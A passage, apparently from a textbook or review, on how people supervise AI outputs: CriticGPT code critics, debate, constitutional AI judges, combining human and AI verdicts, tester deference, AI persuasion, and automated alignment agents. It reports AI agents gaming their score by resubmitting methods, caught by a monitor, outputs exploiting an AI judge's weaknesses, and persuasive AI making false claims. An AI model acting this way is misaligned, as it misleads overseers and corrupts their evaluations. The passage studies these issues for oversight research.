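where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique quotes, and *m* is a setting. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. With m = 0.1, the shorter one wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With m = 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones, so *m* sets how many false alarms to accept for each extra bug. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

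### Reviewing code with and without CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT as an assistant by filling in reviewers' forms with its comments. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Other contractors then compared the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the results for natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier tester had caught.

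| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors preferred the assisted reviews to those from people working alone in 60% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's own reviews to the unassisted ones in 63%. A person working with the critic therefore added little to its thoroughness but removed some of its false claims. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs, which were harder to spot, than people did. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries.

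In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. One of CriticGPT's comments identified that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. Some comments exaggerated how serious other issues in the program were, so a tester who trusted every comment would have marked the code too harshly.

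The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a tester had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second tester reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without criticism, a second tester rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The difference doesn't measure the benefit of help alone, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Some testers may also have accepted false criticism.

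In a more direct test, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

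Nobody in this project trained a model on the assisted reviews to see whether it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones. If every tester sees the same misleading criticism, voting will not remove the resulting errors.

### Debate before a judge

A critic argues against an answer that no model has to defend. In debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. For the ticket question, the model defending 8 dollars could point to the line "6 × 7 = 48", and the judge would only need to check that product. The hope is that an opponent will also find the weak point in a long proof, so the judge doesn't have to read all of it.

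*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about short stories they had not read. The models supported their answers with quotations. For comparison, in other sessions a single adviser argued for a right or wrong answer chosen at random. Judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with one adviser. With a single adviser, their most common difficulty by far was getting the key evidence, which they asked for but often didn't receive. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote whatever the other side leaves out.

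Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how well the debaters argue. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. When AI models did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, which is not a significant difference. Those models were poor at making a wrong answer convincing, so judges had less need of an opposing debater. As models get better at arguing for wrong answers, a single adviser becomes more likely to mislead judges, and debate can prevent more errors.

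In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a fact-checking experiment in which debate did not help. Testers who saw two AI arguments about a sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't, judged no more accurately than testers without help. These testers could search the web themselves, and neither model replied to the other. The researchers conclude from earlier work that debate helps only when the debaters know something the person judging doesn't.

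People also bring existing beliefs to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When judges with mainstream views stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after hearing one adviser and by 9.9% after a debate.

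### AI judges with written principles

Developers can also replace testers with a language model. They write down the principles that good answers should follow, and the model uses them to choose the better of two answers. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on testers' choices. Anthropic researchers introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. Jain and colleagues point out that people still have to write the principles, and that developers still use human judgements to train and evaluate AI judges.

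Using an AI judge avoids some of the errors testers make when they get tired or hurry to finish a batch, and its standards don't drift as testers' do if the version is fixed. It can also be more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI judge was correct on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical tester and 80.6% for a majority vote of testers.

Other human errors remain. If testers favour confident wording, an AI judge trained on their choices may favour it too. The Qwen Team's AI judges favoured longer answers until the team changed the judges' input. Like the instructions to human testers, written principles such as "prefer the harmless answer" don't specify whose idea of harm to use.

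An AI judge may also share blind spots with the system it judges, and an output can exploit the judge's particular weaknesses (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). Adding a second AI judge gives only partial protection. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how strongly different judges tended to make mistakes on the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but 0.41 between people and an AI model. People can therefore be a useful check even when they are less accurate than a second model.

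### When combining judgements works

If people and AI make different mistakes, a project can try to use each where it is more reliable. Jain and colleagues ran their AI judge 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed on a verdict as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict, and otherwise they used the testers' majority vote. The improvement over AI alone is

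gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using their judgments raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. When they also saw web evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used for these results, so they may be slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also worked.

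Two studies from 2026 tried similar combinations on more varied questions, including some about whether an AI was being deceptive.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Combined, without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | No consistent gain |

Xu's gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Across the 260 combinations that Shi's team tried, with and without assistance, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout. That figure understates the loss, because it uses whichever rule for choosing between the sources did best on the test questions.

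The people in these experiments knew things that the AI didn't. They were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of Xu's questions and 12.7% of Shi's. If someone had always known whether to use the person's answer or the AI's, Shi's combined accuracy would have been 78.0%. But in Xu's deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Combining answers worked for fact-checking because people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low.

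### Testers who defer to a wrong assistant

People can't correct an AI's mistakes if they copy them. Shi and colleagues compared the most common answer among three testers with and without AI help. One kind of help showed three possible answers from Claude Sonnet with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% with it. Another kind divided the task into smaller questions, many with Gemini's answers already filled in, and the corresponding figures were 36.2% and 21.8%.

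Sonnet got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Testers without help answered about 127 of those 347 correctly, while testers who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered about 71 correctly. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because testers with suggestions did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The study didn't establish that the help caused these differences, but Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When they showed testers the AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but didn't rise significantly where it was wrong.

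The form of the help affects testers' accuracy. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of their fact-checking assistant on sentences where the AI had low confidence. The best version showed search results and quotations from websites, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. With this version, testers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made testers significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

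Help that works at first may later stop being useful. By a later round, the same pool of testers had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved their verdicts, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made their verdicts less accurate. A project therefore needs to retest its assistant as its testers gain experience.

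Such a test should use outputs whose correct verdicts the project already knows, and report results separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose an assistant judges 160 of 200 outputs correctly. With its help, testers' accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on those outputs but falls from 60% to 40% on the other 40. Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but testers correct only 16 of the assistant's errors, down from 24. If the project already has the AI's verdicts, it is paying testers mainly for those corrections.

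Asking testers to record a verdict before they see the AI's advice can make them less likely to defer to it, according to earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues cite. The first verdict also gives the project an independent judgement to compare with the tester's final one.

### A persuasive adviser

Deference may become harder to prevent as AI gets better at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss political issues with an AI model or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers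 did.

The AI's advantage appears to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

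The participants were members of the public forming opinions, not testers told to check an answer, but a tester who reads a long AI argument under time pressure is in a similar position. Most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a tester who submits a verdict within minutes. Limiting an assistant to a few short points, each with a quotation the tester can check, is a sensible precaution, although the researchers did not test it on people judging AI outputs. Debate might also help if the effects of two equally persuasive models cancel each other out.

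### Automating the repair

AI can also take over the engineers' part of the cycle, devising a training method to address a known failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave this job to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information, and had five agents work on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small language model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

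The score combined three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a share of 0.5. The researchers then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If three tests have shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore got no credit for a method that left any test unimproved. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

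For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the failures in most of the longer conversations that an automatic auditing tool conducted.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its result, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI. The result shows that automatic search can produce useful methods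 for about 4 dollars an hour per agent when a test can score them.

An AI monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

People still had to decide which failures to work on and which tests represented them. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test, so that agents could start from a tester's report. For failures that are hard to test, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains a critical error that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. Developers could then believe they had repaired a system when they hadn't. Without a reliable test, the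 agents' score would have to depend on someone's approval, and they could find methods that only look successful.
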